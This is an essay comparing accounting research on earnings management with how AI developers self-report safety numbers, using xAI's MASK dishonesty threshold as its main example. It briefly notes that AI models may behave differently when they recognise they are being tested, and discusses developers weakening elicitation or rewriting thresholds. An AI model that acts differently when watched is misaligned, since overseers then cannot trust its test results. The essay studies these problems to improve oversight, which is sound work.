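# Earnings management research as a model for discretionary AI safety reporting

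## Self-measured safety numbers and the comparison with company earnings

Earnings management is company managers' use of judgement to influence the profit their company reports. Accounting researchers have studied it since the 1980s, and some of their methods let outsiders look for it using only published accounts. Developers of advanced AI models are now in a similar position to those managers, because they measure many of their own safety numbers and often choose the limits used to judge them. Whether the accounting methods also work on AI safety reports is an open question that depends on the details of both kinds of number.

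In its safety framework of 30 December 2025, for example, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, said it would accept a model for deployment if the model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was less than 1 in 2. Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed the test to separate honesty from accuracy. The tester asks the model a question neutrally, asks again while pressing it to lie, and compares the answers. A model that is only ignorant should give the same wrong answer both times. xAI does this kind of testing on its own products. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it assessed the model for malicious use and loss of control.

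xAI dropped the limit in the version of the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, which gave no figure for MASK and based the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, counted 44 material changes between those two xAI documents; xAI published no account of any of them. The company renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still has an entry for a test named "MASK-Rectified", so the company kept some version of the measurement after dropping the limit.

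A dishonesty rate of this kind is a self-measured indicator, a number that an organisation produces about itself and that others use to judge it. The figure of 1 in 2 was a threshold, a value at which the consequences of the indicator change sharply. The favourable side of a threshold is the side where the reporter wants to be, such as below a limit on risk or above a target for profit. Shading means using permitted discretion to move the reported number towards that side. Nothing in xAI's history is evidence that it shaded a result, but the company controlled the test, the limit and the decision to drop the limit.

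*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier xAI framework with the same limit, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended, with disastrous results. That may well be right, in which case the number in this example hardly mattered. But this is an objection to the choice of test, and a company has as much room to shade its result on a badly chosen test as on a good one.

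### Frameworks, safety cases and safety performance indicators

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer commits to adding protections, delaying release or stopping development if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of capability or behaviour. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

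Most of these thresholds are written in words, not numbers. Anthropic, for example, described one as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. The MASK limit is therefore unusually clear compared with the thresholds in a typical framework. When a threshold is in words, the developer decides both what score a model gets and what score would count as crossing it.

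Test results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey address it. Too little effort makes a model look less capable than it is, and therefore safer when the capability being tested is dangerous.

The documents now have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of a material change, to publish the new text with a justification. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Zhu points out that neither regime requires developers to identify every commitment they change.

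A safety case goes further than a framework by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Suppose a developer argues that a chatbot is safe to offer to the public because a filter stops at least 99% of requests for help with weapons. The 99% comes from tests before release, and users may later find ways around the filter. A safety performance indicator is a number tracked to check that such an assumption still holds, here the share of dangerous requests that the filter stops in regular checks after release. If it fell to 95%, the argument would fail as written, and the developer would have to repair the filter or the argument. Under a looser provision in xAI's June 2026 framework, which sets no numerical trigger, the company may re-evaluate a model if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting its risks has materially changed.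 Where the developer itself collects the indicator, the safety case also rests on a self-measured number.

### Earnings, cash and accruals

Earnings are a company's profit for a period. They differ from cash flow, the money that came in less the money that went out, because accountants try to record a sale in the period when it happens and not when the customer pays. The gap between the two is the accrual:

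earnings = cash flow + accruals

A firm might deliver goods worth 100,000 dollars in December and let its customers pay the next year, having already spent 70,000 dollars in cash to make the goods. Its cash flow from the sale that year is minus 70,000 dollars, which makes a profitable deal look like a loss. Accountants instead count the 100,000 dollars as revenue at once, but they must then subtract an estimate of bad debts, the part that customers will never pay. In this example, the firm's past experience would support any estimate from 4% to 10%, and customers who owe 10,000 dollars eventually default.

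| Dollars | Estimate of 10% | Estimate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 cash flow | −70,000 | −70,000 |
| Year 1 accruals | +90,000 | +96,000 |
| **Year 1 earnings** | **20,000** | **26,000** |
| Year 2 cash flow | +90,000 | +90,000 |
| Year 2 accruals | −90,000 | −96,000 |
| **Year 2 earnings** | **0** | **−6,000** |
| Earnings over both years | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The lower estimate shifts 6,000 dollars of earnings into the first year without changing the two-year total. The 6,000-dollar loss in the second year is a reversal, because the firm has to correct its earlier favourable estimate once the customers fail to pay. If the rest of the business loses 23,000 dollars in the first year, the firm reports a loss of 3,000 dollars with the 10% estimate and a profit of 3,000 dollars with the 4% estimate, even though both estimates are defensible.

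*Earnings Quality* (Dechow and Schrand, 2004) describes the same mechanism across a whole economy. In a boom, optimistic estimates add to earnings that are already good. When growth slows, bad debts rise and the optimistic accruals reverse, just as managers face the high targets set during the boom.

Accountants tolerate the estimates because current earnings predict future earnings better than current cash flow does, according to Dechow and Schrand's monograph. The manager's estimate contains information about who is likely to pay. A rule that removed all judgement would remove that information along with the opportunity to shade the numbers.

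### Earnings management, fraud and honest error

In a 1999 review, Paul Healy and James Wahlen defined earnings management as managers' use of judgement in reporting, or in arranging transactions, to alter the accounts, either to mislead some stakeholders about how the business is doing or to influence contracts whose outcome depends on the reported numbers. The definition is often repeated, including by Needles, Powers and Senyigit.

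In the definition, "arranging transactions" includes changes to the business itself. For example, a manager may cut research spending in December mainly to reach a profit target, without altering any estimate. Accounting researchers call this real-activities manipulation. The second purpose, influencing contracts, need not involve deceiving anyone. If a bonus depends on profit, or a bank can call in a loan when profit falls too low, the reported profit can trigger the bonus or keep the bank from calling in the loan even if everyone involved suspects how the manager arrived at it. Anderson's summary of the review lists market valuation, managers' pay, contracts of this sort and the costs of regulation as the motives that researchers have found.

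The bad-debt estimate shows how shading differs from honest error and from fraud. A manager who picks 4% because nearly all recent customers have paid has made an honest error if a recession then makes that figure too low. One who thinks 8% is more likely but picks 4% because it turns a loss into a profit has shaded the number within the permitted range. One who picks 4% knowing that customers owing half the money are already bankrupt, or who invents the sale, has committed fraud. Dechow and Schrand treat aggressive accounting and fraud as points on one scale, and their cases from the fraud end involve large sums. WorldCom recorded more than 11 billion dollars of spending as assets instead of expenses. Xerox booked revenue from long leases years too early, and its restatement, the published correction of its earlier figures, came to more than 1.4 billion dollars.

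An outsider who sees only "4%" in the accounts cannot tell the honest error from the deliberate shading. The later reversal doesn't help, because it happens to both managers. Dechow and Schrand also note that some companies report low-quality earnings numbers without any manipulation, particularly fast-growing companies and those whose assets are intangible. The same is probably true of AI developers, whose tests are new and unsettled. xAI wrote in 2025 that sound, realistic evaluations are hard to build.

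This is why accounting researchers work mostly with patterns across many reports. They estimate a firm's normal accruals and treat the unexplained remainder, called the discretionary accrual, as a possible sign of judgement. They also look for bunching, where more firms than expected report a tiny profit and fewer than expected report a tiny loss.

### What the two settings share

Company managers and AI developers both know things that the readers of their reports do not. A manager, for example, knows which customers are slow to pay. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same imbalance between AI developers and governments. It proposes that developers report incidents, near misses and the results of their safety tests, including tests by outsiders.

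Managers reporting earnings and developers reporting safety results also both exercise judgement that it would not be sensible to remove. The defence of discretion in AI testing resembles the defence of discretion over accruals. In its framework, Microsoft justifies thresholds stated in words by the flexibility they offer while the understanding of risk assessment is still at an early stage. In both settings, small differences near a threshold can have large effects. For example, a dishonesty rate of 49% would have met xAI's condition for release, but 51% would not.

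The AI threshold was less strict than that suggests, though. In the same 2025 document, xAI said that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. A developer with such a clause has less reason to shade its results, because it can miss the limit and still release the model.

### Where they differ

Companies in the same country report under common accounting standards, so an analyst can compare one firm's bad-debt estimate with another's. AI developers choose their own tests, write their own thresholds, and revise both. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in which the company called its risk thresholds "speculative". A reviewer can hardly establish whether a model crossed a threshold that the developer is still revising.

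An AI developer that is about to exceed its own safety limit can withdraw or rewrite the limit, whereas a manager who is about to fall short of zero profit can only change the earnings figure. If developers changed their limits in this way, a search for suspicious results just below a limit would find nothing.

Listed companies must also have independent auditors check their accounts. The Californian and European duties that Zhu describes concern publication and notice, which is much less than an annual audit of the numbers. Outside review would help, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that reviewers who also sell consulting or model evaluation may wrongly pass a company as compliant. The same problem has arisen in accounting, where Dechow and Schrand describe new American rules meant to stop auditors from compromising their work for consulting fees.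 Mandatory audits also did not prevent the frauds at WorldCom and Enron.

The biggest difference for a statistician is the amount of data. Three thousand companies that report every quarter produce 12,000 earnings figures a year, all in the same unit and with the same zero point. If each of the twelve developers released four major models a year, they would produce 48 sets of results, spread over different tests and thresholds. That is too few comparable results to detect bunching.

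Earnings also have a built-in check, because an optimistic estimate leads to a loss when the expected cash does not arrive. A favourable dishonesty rate has no such check. The developer replaces the model with a newer one, tests that one, and may never learn whether the earlier figure was right. An AI model, unlike accounts receivable, may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as xAI acknowledged in 2025. A safety number can therefore be misleading even if the developer makes no error and does not slant the result.

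### Earlier comparisons

As of October 2026, no study appears to have applied the statistical tests of earnings management to AI safety reports, though it would be easy to miss one that used different terms. The closest work takes other approaches. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall argue that developers may have incentives to conceal or distort evidence of risk. They classify the possible practices, from steering what research is done to avoiding acknowledgement of its results, and draw parallels with the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. They do not estimate how often these practices occur.

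Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. This is mildly reassuring about developers' honesty in general, but it is only weak evidence about safety numbers, because outsiders can run GPQA themselves and could expose an inflated score. xAI's other numerical limit of 2025, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, was measured using an internal benchmark that xAI had built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, so an outsider without those questions cannot repeat the measurement.

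## From 1985: estimating the discretionary part of a reported number

An outsider usually cannot redo a company's estimate of its bad debts, but can work out which way the manager would like to move the profit figure and then check whether many companies' accruals tend to move it in that direction. Healy did this for executives' bonuses in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (1984, published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 1985). Later researchers built statistical models of what a company's accruals would normally be.

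### Bonus plans with a floor and a cap

In 1980, nine in ten of the thousand largest American manufacturers paid bonuses that depended on reported earnings. The usual plan set aside a percentage of the earnings above a floor. Standard Oil of California, for example, could put into its bonus fund 2% of the amount by which its income exceeded 6% of its invested capital. Some plans also had a cap, above which earnings added nothing to the fund.

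Healy reasoned that these bonus plans can tempt managers to report either higher or lower earnings, because a manager who raises earnings this year has to report that much less later. Earlier studies had assumed that the plans always tempt managers to report more. Suppose a plan pays 2% of earnings between a floor of $100 million and a cap of $150 million, and the manager can shift up to $10 million between this year and next. Suppose also that next year's earnings will fall comfortably between the floor and the cap, and that the manager values a bonus paid next year at 95% of the same bonus paid now.

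| Earnings before discretion (millions) | Best shift for the manager | Reported earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | −10 | 70 |
| 105 | −10 | 95 |
| 120 | +10 | 130 |
| 145 | +5 | 150 |
| 170 | −10 | 160 |

At 80 million, the manager cannot reach the floor, so the manager reports an even lower profit and saves 10 million for next year. Accountants call this taking a bath. At 170 million, the manager is already assured of the maximum bonus and again saves profit that would not increase this year's bonus.

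At 105 million, the manager does better by lowering earnings. Raising them to 115 million would bring a bonus on 15 million now but lose the bonus on 10 million next year. Lowering them gives up this year's small bonus but adds 10 million to next year's earnings, which is worth more. With these numbers, the manager switches from lowering earnings to raising them at about 109 million, although a manager who expected a terrible next year would switch below the floor.

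That result depends on the shape of the plan. The bonus grows gradually from zero, so a manager who barely clears the floor gains almost nothing. If clearing the floor brought a lump sum, the manager would have the strongest reason to raise profit when earnings were just below it. A limit that decides whether an AI model can be released is closer to the lump-sum case. A developer also can't save a good test result for its next model, so when a model is far from the limit, the developer has little reason to adjust the reported result in either direction.

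Healy tested his predictions on 94 of the 250 largest American industrial companies, using the terms of their bonus plans. This gave him 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. He could not observe discretionary accruals, so he used total accruals instead. Total accruals are usually negative because depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear of buildings and machines, lowers earnings without using cash.

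Under plans with no cap, accruals averaged −3.7% of assets in years when earnings fell below the floor and −1.6% in other years, as he had predicted. But accruals were negative slightly less often below the floor (62% of company-years) than in other years (64%), which does not fit the theory. Results for plans with both a floor and a cap fitted the theory better. Across all the plans, changes in inventory were positive in 80% of the years when higher earnings would have raised the bonus, 69% of the years above a cap and 59% of the years below a floor.

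Healy saw that the way he sorted the data could have produced the result at the floor. A company with an unavoidable write-down has both low earnings and negative accruals, so it falls in the below-floor group even if its manager used no discretion.

Healy had a better comparison for the cap. He matched companies that had passed their cap with companies that had similar cash flows but no cap in their plans, and divided them into ten groups by cash flow. Companies past their cap had lower accruals than the uncapped companies in nine of the ten groups. Companies that had a cap but had not reached it had higher accruals than the uncapped companies, also in nine groups. The comparison assumes that companies with and without caps are otherwise alike, for which Healy had only weak evidence, but it removes the most obvious alternative explanation.

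Later work supported his doubts about the floor. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, a conference paper, describes the evidence since Healy as mixed. In 1995, Holthausen and colleagues confirmed that managers hold profit down at the cap but found no baths below the floor, and they attributed Healy's result there to his method. The same year, Gaver and colleagues found that managers below the floor tend to raise profit, which smooths earnings from year to year. The evidence is decent that managers defer profit once they have secured the maximum bonus, but much weaker that they reduce it further when the target is out of reach.

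### The Jones model and its modified version

Healy could compare companies with similar cash flows and different bonus plans. Researchers often have no such comparison, and then they need an estimate of what a company's accruals would have been without any shading. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, obtained one by regression, a statistical method for finding the coefficients with which some variables best predict another:

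total accruals = a + b₁ × change in revenue + b₂ × property, plant and equipment + residual

Every variable is divided by the company's assets, which makes large and small companies comparable. Growing sales usually bring more unpaid customer bills and more inventory, so b₁ tends to be positive. Buildings and machines depreciate, so b₂ tends to be negative. The residual, the part of accruals that the equation does not predict, is the discretionary accrual.

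Jones used the model to study companies whose industries were seeking protection from imports. The US International Trade Commission could recommend tariffs or quotas if imports had seriously injured an industry. Low profits helped to show injury, so these companies, unusually, stood to gain from reporting lower profits. Jones fitted the equation to data from earlier years for 23 companies in five industries, then used it to predict their accruals during the investigations. Their actual accruals were significantly lower than predicted in the year of the investigation, as one would expect if managers were trying to make their companies look injured.

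The companies may also really have been injured. A producer losing customers to imports writes down unsold stock and has fewer new bills to collect, and an equation with two predictors may not capture all of that. In a later study, *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, Godsell, Welker and Zhang found less downward management among companies that were raising money from investors or lenders and so had a reason to look healthy. Real injury alone would not obviously produce that difference. Godsell and his co-authors concluded that current methods can detect accrual management when researchers can clearly identify the incentive.

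The Jones model misses one common way of raising profit. A manager who ships goods early on credit in December raises both revenue and the amount customers owe. The equation predicts higher accruals because revenue has risen, so the early sale looks normal. In 1995 Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney proposed subtracting the increase in what customers owe from the increase in revenue before making the prediction. Under this modified Jones model, any accrual that comes from an increase in credit sales counts as discretionary.

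The modified model overcorrects. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, found that an extra 100 dollars of sales ordinarily adds about 7 dollars of unpaid customer bills. The model attributes those 7 dollars to the manager's discretion, so a fast-growing company can look suspicious just because it is growing. A company that builds up stock because it correctly expects to sell more next year can look suspicious too.

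The average coefficients in their regressions, which covered American companies from 1988 to 2000, were 0.043 for the adjusted change in revenue and −0.051 for property, plant and equipment. To see how the model works, take an imaginary company whose revenue growth, after the adjustment for unpaid bills, is 0.10 of its assets and whose plant is 0.60 of its assets, and set the constant a to zero:

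normal accruals = 0.043 × 0.10 − 0.051 × 0.60 ≈ −0.026

If the company reports accruals of −0.010, then

discretionary accruals = −0.010 − (−0.026) = +0.016

With assets of 500 million dollars, the discretionary part comes to 8 million. If the company reported a profit of 5 million, its manager may have turned a loss of 3 million into a profit, though this estimate alone doesn't prove it.

Researchers can learn almost nothing from one company's residual because the model is so imprecise. It explains only about 9% of the variation in accruals in the data of Dechow and colleagues. If accruals in an industry have a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of 10% of assets, the residuals still have one of about 9.5%, so a residual of 1.6% is ordinary. Researchers can learn something from the average residual of many companies with the same incentive.

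### Reversals and the persistence of earnings

Healy's model assumed that discretionary accruals sum to zero over a manager's time at the company. A simulated company in *Accruals*, a chapter of an online textbook on accounting research, helps illustrate this. The company sells everything on credit, and 3% of its sales turn into bad debts the next year. Suppose it sells $1,000 of goods every year but always allows for bad debts of only 1% of sales.

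In the first year, the company's profit is 20 dollars too high. In the second, it again allows 20 dollars too little for the new sales, but it also has to absorb the 20 dollars it failed to allow for the year before. The two errors cancel, so the second year's profit is correct. A constant bias raises profit once, and after that only to the extent that sales grow. A manager who wants the same boost every year has to make the estimates more optimistic each time or bias other estimates too. An AI developer that tests every new model with equally weak elicitation, by contrast, gets the full benefit each time.

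Sloan (1996), in *Do Stock Prices Fully Reflect Information in Accruals and Cash Flows*, split earnings into cash flow and accruals and estimated how much of each persists into the next year's earnings. Across 40,679 company-years from 1962 to 1991, about 86 cents of each dollar of cash earnings persisted, compared with about 77 cents of each dollar of accruals.

Some companies depend on accruals for all of their profit, even though the difference looks small. The textbook chapter repeats part of Sloan's analysis on similar data. In the tenth of company-years with the highest accruals, earnings averaged 15.4% of assets while cash flow averaged −1.8%. In the tenth with the lowest accruals, earnings averaged 3.5% and cash flow 21.1%, so a reader who looked only at earnings would rank the two groups wrongly on cash.

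Investors seem to have made roughly this mistake. Sloan found that shares in companies with high accruals later did worse than comparable shares. The losses came disproportionately around later earnings announcements, when the weaker profits became public. Buying shares in the companies with the lowest accruals and betting against those with the highest would have earned about 10% in the first year, before trading costs.

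Sloan's result shows that accruals are, on average, the less reliable part of earnings, and that readers can fail to use a warning even when it is in the published accounts. The lower persistence of accruals does not show that managers shaded the numbers, since honest errors also reverse, and so does inventory that a company built up for demand that never came.

### Weak tests and false alarms

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested five models of accruals, including both versions of the Jones model, in the 1995 paper that introduced the modified version. They applied the models to randomly chosen company-years, company-years whose accruals they had inflated by a known amount, companies that the US securities regulator had accused of overstating earnings, and companies with extremely good or bad results.

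On the random samples, the models produced false alarms about as often as expected. The modified Jones model was best at detecting manipulation, but all five were weak at detecting it at plausible sizes, from 1% to 5% of assets. A researcher needed several hundred companies to have a reasonable chance of detecting a shift of 1%.

The figures from the worked example give a similar number. If residuals have a standard deviation of 9.5% of assets, a researcher needs about 560 companies that have all shaded their reports in the same direction to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 1% of assets, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 48 reports, the rough yearly number of AI results estimated earlier, the average shift would have to be more than a third of a standard deviation to be detected as reliably. Even that assumes comparable results and a model of what is normal for them.

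The false alarms came from the companies with extreme results. Tests on these samples found earnings management much more often than the nominal error rate allowed, even though the researchers had no reason to suspect the companies. Normal accruals depend partly on how well the business is doing, but the models account only for revenue and plant. Fast growth tends to continue for a while, very high or low earnings tend to drift back towards the average, and accounting rules require companies to recognise many losses sooner than gains. A company in real trouble may therefore have unusually low accruals even if its manager has not manipulated them. This bears directly on Jones's study, whose companies were asking for protection because they were in trouble.

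S. P. Kothari, Andrew Leone and Charles Wasley proposed a remedy in 2005. For each company under suspicion, the researcher finds the company in the same industry and year with the closest return on assets, which is profit divided by assets. The researcher then subtracts the match's discretionary accrual from the suspected company's. If the company in the worked example has a discretionary accrual of +0.016 and its match has one of +0.012, only +0.004 remains. The +0.012 presumably reflects something that happens to any company in that industry with that return on assets.

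Matching makes the tests more reliable for companies with unusual performance, but it also adds noise, because the researcher subtracts the matched company's noisy residual from the suspect company's. If the two residuals are unrelated, the researcher needs about twice as many suspect companies to detect the same shift, or over 1,100 in the example above.

A worse problem arises when the suspicion concerns a level of profit. Suppose a researcher thinks companies shade their accounts to report a tiny profit instead of a tiny loss. The closest match for a company with a tiny profit is another company with a tiny profit, whose manager had the same temptation. If both shaded by the same amount, the subtraction removes all of the shading. Kothari and his co-authors therefore recommended matching for cases where the suspected management does not vary with performance, or where the researcher has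 no reason to suspect the matched companies.

### How common is earnings management?

Researchers can also estimate prevalence by asking the people who prepare the accounts. Ilia Dichev, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 375 finance chiefs. According to Goizueta Business School's *CFOs & earnings misrepresentation*, they concluded that about 20% of companies intentionally distort their earnings in any given period while staying within accounting rules. In the 2013 version of the study, the finance chiefs estimated that the typical distortion at such a company is about 10% of earnings per share. The motives they described included raising the share price, hitting an earnings target, and concern for their own pay and careers.

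The finance chiefs also described warning signs, including earnings that do not correspond to cash flow from operations and unexplained departures from what is normal among a company's peers. These are close to what the accrual models measure, so finance chiefs and the researchers trying to detect their use of discretion seem to look for the same things. A finance chief can also ask why a company differs from its peers and judge the answer, which a regression cannot do.

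The 20% figure is an informed opinion, not a count. The researchers asked about companies in general because few people would admit to distorting their own accounts. Finance chiefs know how the work is done, but they see little of what happens inside other firms. A few famous scandals could also have influenced their answers.

In *Accounting Informs Investors and Earnings Management is Rife: Two Questionable Beliefs* (2013), Ray Ball, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, argued that academics were more confident that earnings management was widespread than the evidence justified. The record of the accrual models gives his argument considerable support. The models leave most of the variation in accruals unexplained, so a researcher who treats every large residual as manipulation will find manipulation nearly everywhere.

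But because the models are weak, researchers also cannot use them to refute the finance chiefs. Suppose that 600 of 3,000 listed companies inflate their earnings by 10%, and that earnings are normally 5% of assets. The inflation would be 0.5% of assets. With residuals as noisy as those in the worked example, a researcher would need about 2,200 inflating companies to have a good chance of detecting it. Even a researcher with a list of the 600 would probably fail to confirm the inflation from their accruals.

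## From 1995: the shortage of results just below earnings targets

Researchers can look for bunching, a surplus of tiny profits and a shortage of tiny losses, by counting reported results. Unlike the Jones model, this method doesn't require an estimate of each company's normal accruals. It does require an estimate of what the counts would have been if companies had not shaded their results, and the main dispute has been over that estimate.

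### Counting companies on each side of zero

Hayn (1995), in *The information content of losses*, found unusually few small losses in American companies' earnings from 1962 to 1990. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, developed a statistical test for this shortage. Using American data from 1976 to 1994, they divided each company's profit or loss by the market value of its shares, to compare large and small companies, and counted the companies in each narrow interval. Small losses and small falls in earnings from the previous year were unusually rare, while small profits and small rises were unusually common. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss managed to report a profit, and that 8% to 12% of those heading for a small fall managed to report a rise.

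Dechow and colleagues repeated the count at zero for 47,847 company-years from 1988 to 2000. These are the four intervals closest to zero:

| Earnings as a share of market value | Company-years |
|---|---|
| −1.0% to −0.5% | 429 |
| −0.5% to 0 | 368 |
| 0 to 0.5% | 845 |
| 0.5% to 1.0% | 801 |

Burgstahler and Dichev's test assumes that, without earnings management, the counts would change smoothly from one interval to the next. The expected count in an interval is then the average of the counts in its two neighbours. The researcher divides the difference between the actual and expected counts by its standard deviation:

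statistic = (actual count − expected count) / √variance

variance ≈ Np(1 − p) + ¼N(a + b)(1 − a − b)

N is the total number of reports, p is the share of them in the interval, and a and b are the shares in the two neighbouring intervals. The part of the variance with p comes from chance variation in the interval's own count, and the part with a and b comes from chance variation in the average of the two neighbouring counts.

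Suppose there are 1,000 reports, with 3% in the interval just below zero, 5% in the interval below that and 7% in the interval just above zero. The interval just below zero contains 30 reports, which is 30 fewer than the average of its two neighbours. The variance of this difference is 29.1 + 26.4 = 55.5, so the standard deviation is about 7.45 and the statistic is −30 / 7.45, or about −4.0. If the distribution were smooth, chance would produce a shortage this large less than once in 10,000 samples. The formula slightly overstates the size of the statistic because it treats the counts as independent, although a report in one interval cannot also be in another. Correcting for that gives −3.9.

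In the table's real counts, the interval just below zero has 368 company-years, compared with an expected 637. The statistic is about −10, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

The test is better at detecting a break than at measuring its size. If companies move from just below zero to just above it, they also raise the count in one of the neighbouring intervals used to calculate the expected count, so 637 is probably too high. The test also fails at the peak of a distribution, where the fullest interval naturally contains more companies than the average of its neighbours.

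The test also needs many comparable reports. With 48 reports, the rough yearly number of AI results estimated earlier, the proportions in the worked example would give a statistic of only −0.9. A researcher would need nearly 250 reports to reach −2, the usual standard for ruling out chance.

Dechow and colleagues estimated how many companies had moved by a different method, fitting a straight line and an exponential curve to the counts around zero. They found that 10% to 15% of the companies with small profits were in excess of the expected number. That is about 165 to 250 of the 1,646 companies in the two intervals above zero. If they all came from the two intervals below zero, where 797 companies remained, then 17% to 24% of the companies heading for a small loss crossed into profit. This is well below Burgstahler and Dichev's 30% to 44%, but the samples cover different years, and both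 estimates depend on a guess about the unobserved distribution of earnings without management.

### Last year's earnings and analysts' forecasts

Managers have other targets besides zero. In *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999) looked for bunching at three targets: making a profit, matching the earnings of the same quarter a year earlier, and matching the average forecast of stock analysts. They used quarterly reports from 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996, and grouped earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) into one-cent intervals.

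Degeorge and his co-authors kept only the companies in the middle 80% by share price, instead of dividing earnings by share price. Companies round earnings per share to the nearest cent, so dividing by price can produce an artificial pile of results at zero. A report of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the share price, while a profit of one cent becomes a different percentage for each company.

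They found bunching at all three targets. Their own test statistic, for which a value above 2 is strong evidence of a break, was 6.6 for last year's earnings, 5.6 for analysts' forecasts and 4.4 for a profit of one cent. The result for last year's earnings is particularly clear because the jump occurred at zero change, while the distribution peaked at a rise of three cents.

Companies fell short of analysts' forecasts by a mean of 5.4 cents, but the median company matched its forecast exactly. Most companies met the forecast or beat it slightly, and a few missed it by a long way.

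Managers can also influence this target by talking the forecasts down, so a company can beat a forecast without changing anything in its accounts. Degeorge and colleagues repeat a story from *Fortune* magazine in which Bill Gates and his finance chief gave analysts a bleak view of Microsoft's future, then congratulated each other on having lowered expectations.

To rank the targets, Degeorge and his co-authors checked whether the gap at one target remained among companies that had met or missed another. The gap at a one-cent profit remained in every case. The gap at last year's earnings disappeared among companies making losses, and the gap at analysts' forecasts appeared only among companies that had met the other targets. They concluded that making a profit mattered most and meeting analysts' forecasts mattered least.

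That ranking may have changed soon afterwards. Dechow and colleagues calculated the number of companies just above each target for every company just below it:

| Target | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero profit | 2.78 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| Last year's earnings | 2.06 | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| Analysts' forecast | 1.21 | 1.58 | 1.88 |

Managers may have come to care more about forecasts, or may have become better at lowering them.

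### Why managers close small shortfalls

*Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) explains the gaps by comparing the cost of reaching a target with the benefit. A company that meets its target may get better terms from lenders and suppliers, and investors may value its shares more highly. This benefit is about the same however large the shortfall would have been, but the cost grows with the shortfall, because managers use the cheapest adjustments first and auditors are more likely to object to large ones. Managers therefore close a shortfall only if it is small enough that the cost doesn't exceed the benefit.

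In the main example of Degeorge and his co-authors' model, an executive earns one unit of reward for every unit of reported profit, plus a bonus of 10 for reaching the target. Adding M units to this year's profit removes e^M − 1 units from next year's.

| Shortfall closed | Gain this year | Cost next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 19.1 |

If we ignore the effect on next year's bonus, the executive gains by closing any shortfall of up to about 2.6 units. Halving the bonus reduces this limit to about 2.1. In the full model, an executive who is too far below the target lowers reported earnings even further, or "takes a bath", as in Healy's theory. Here, doing so also makes next year's target easier to reach.

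If executives knew their profit exactly before adjusting it, no company in the model would report a result just below the target. Degeorge and his co-authors also simulated 20,000 reports by executives who knew their profit only approximately. Some executives missed the target by accident and others aimed higher than they needed to, so the simulated results showed a dip just below the target instead of a complete gap, which is closer to the real data.

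A target can influence an executive even if only some of the people judging the company care about it. Suppose one board in four would have a 40% chance of dismissing the executive over a small loss, and the other boards would not mind. If an executive doesn't know which kind of board he has, a small loss carries a 10% risk of dismissal, which may be enough to make him avoid the loss.

If this explanation is right, the gap should be smaller where companies gain less from managing earnings or find it harder to do. The evidence mostly fits. Burgstahler and Dichev found smaller gaps among companies with a poor record of recent profits, which have less to gain from one small profit. Anne Beatty and her co-authors found in 2002 that privately owned banks managed earnings less than banks with publicly traded shares. Burgstahler and Chuk found no gap at zero among companies with a share price below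 one dollar. About a third of those companies had liabilities greater than their assets, so a tiny profit would have done little to reassure anyone.

### High discretionary accruals on both sides of zero

If managers produce the gap through optimistic estimates, companies with small profits should have higher discretionary accruals than companies with small losses. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna tested this with an extended version of the Jones model, which explained about 20% of the variation in accruals, roughly twice as much as the usual version. Discretionary accruals averaged 2.2% of assets among companies with small profits and 1.7% among companies with small losses, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average for all other companies was about zero.

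They then removed every company with positive discretionary accruals. If those companies had caused the gap, it should have shrunk. Instead, the ratio of companies just above zero to companies just below it rose from 2.30 to 2.45.

When the researchers subtracted each company's estimated discretionary accruals from its earnings, the gap disappeared, as if they had recovered the earnings before management. But it also disappeared when they subtracted random numbers with the same spread. Any noisy adjustment will blur a sharp break, so this method would seem to confirm earnings management even if there were none.

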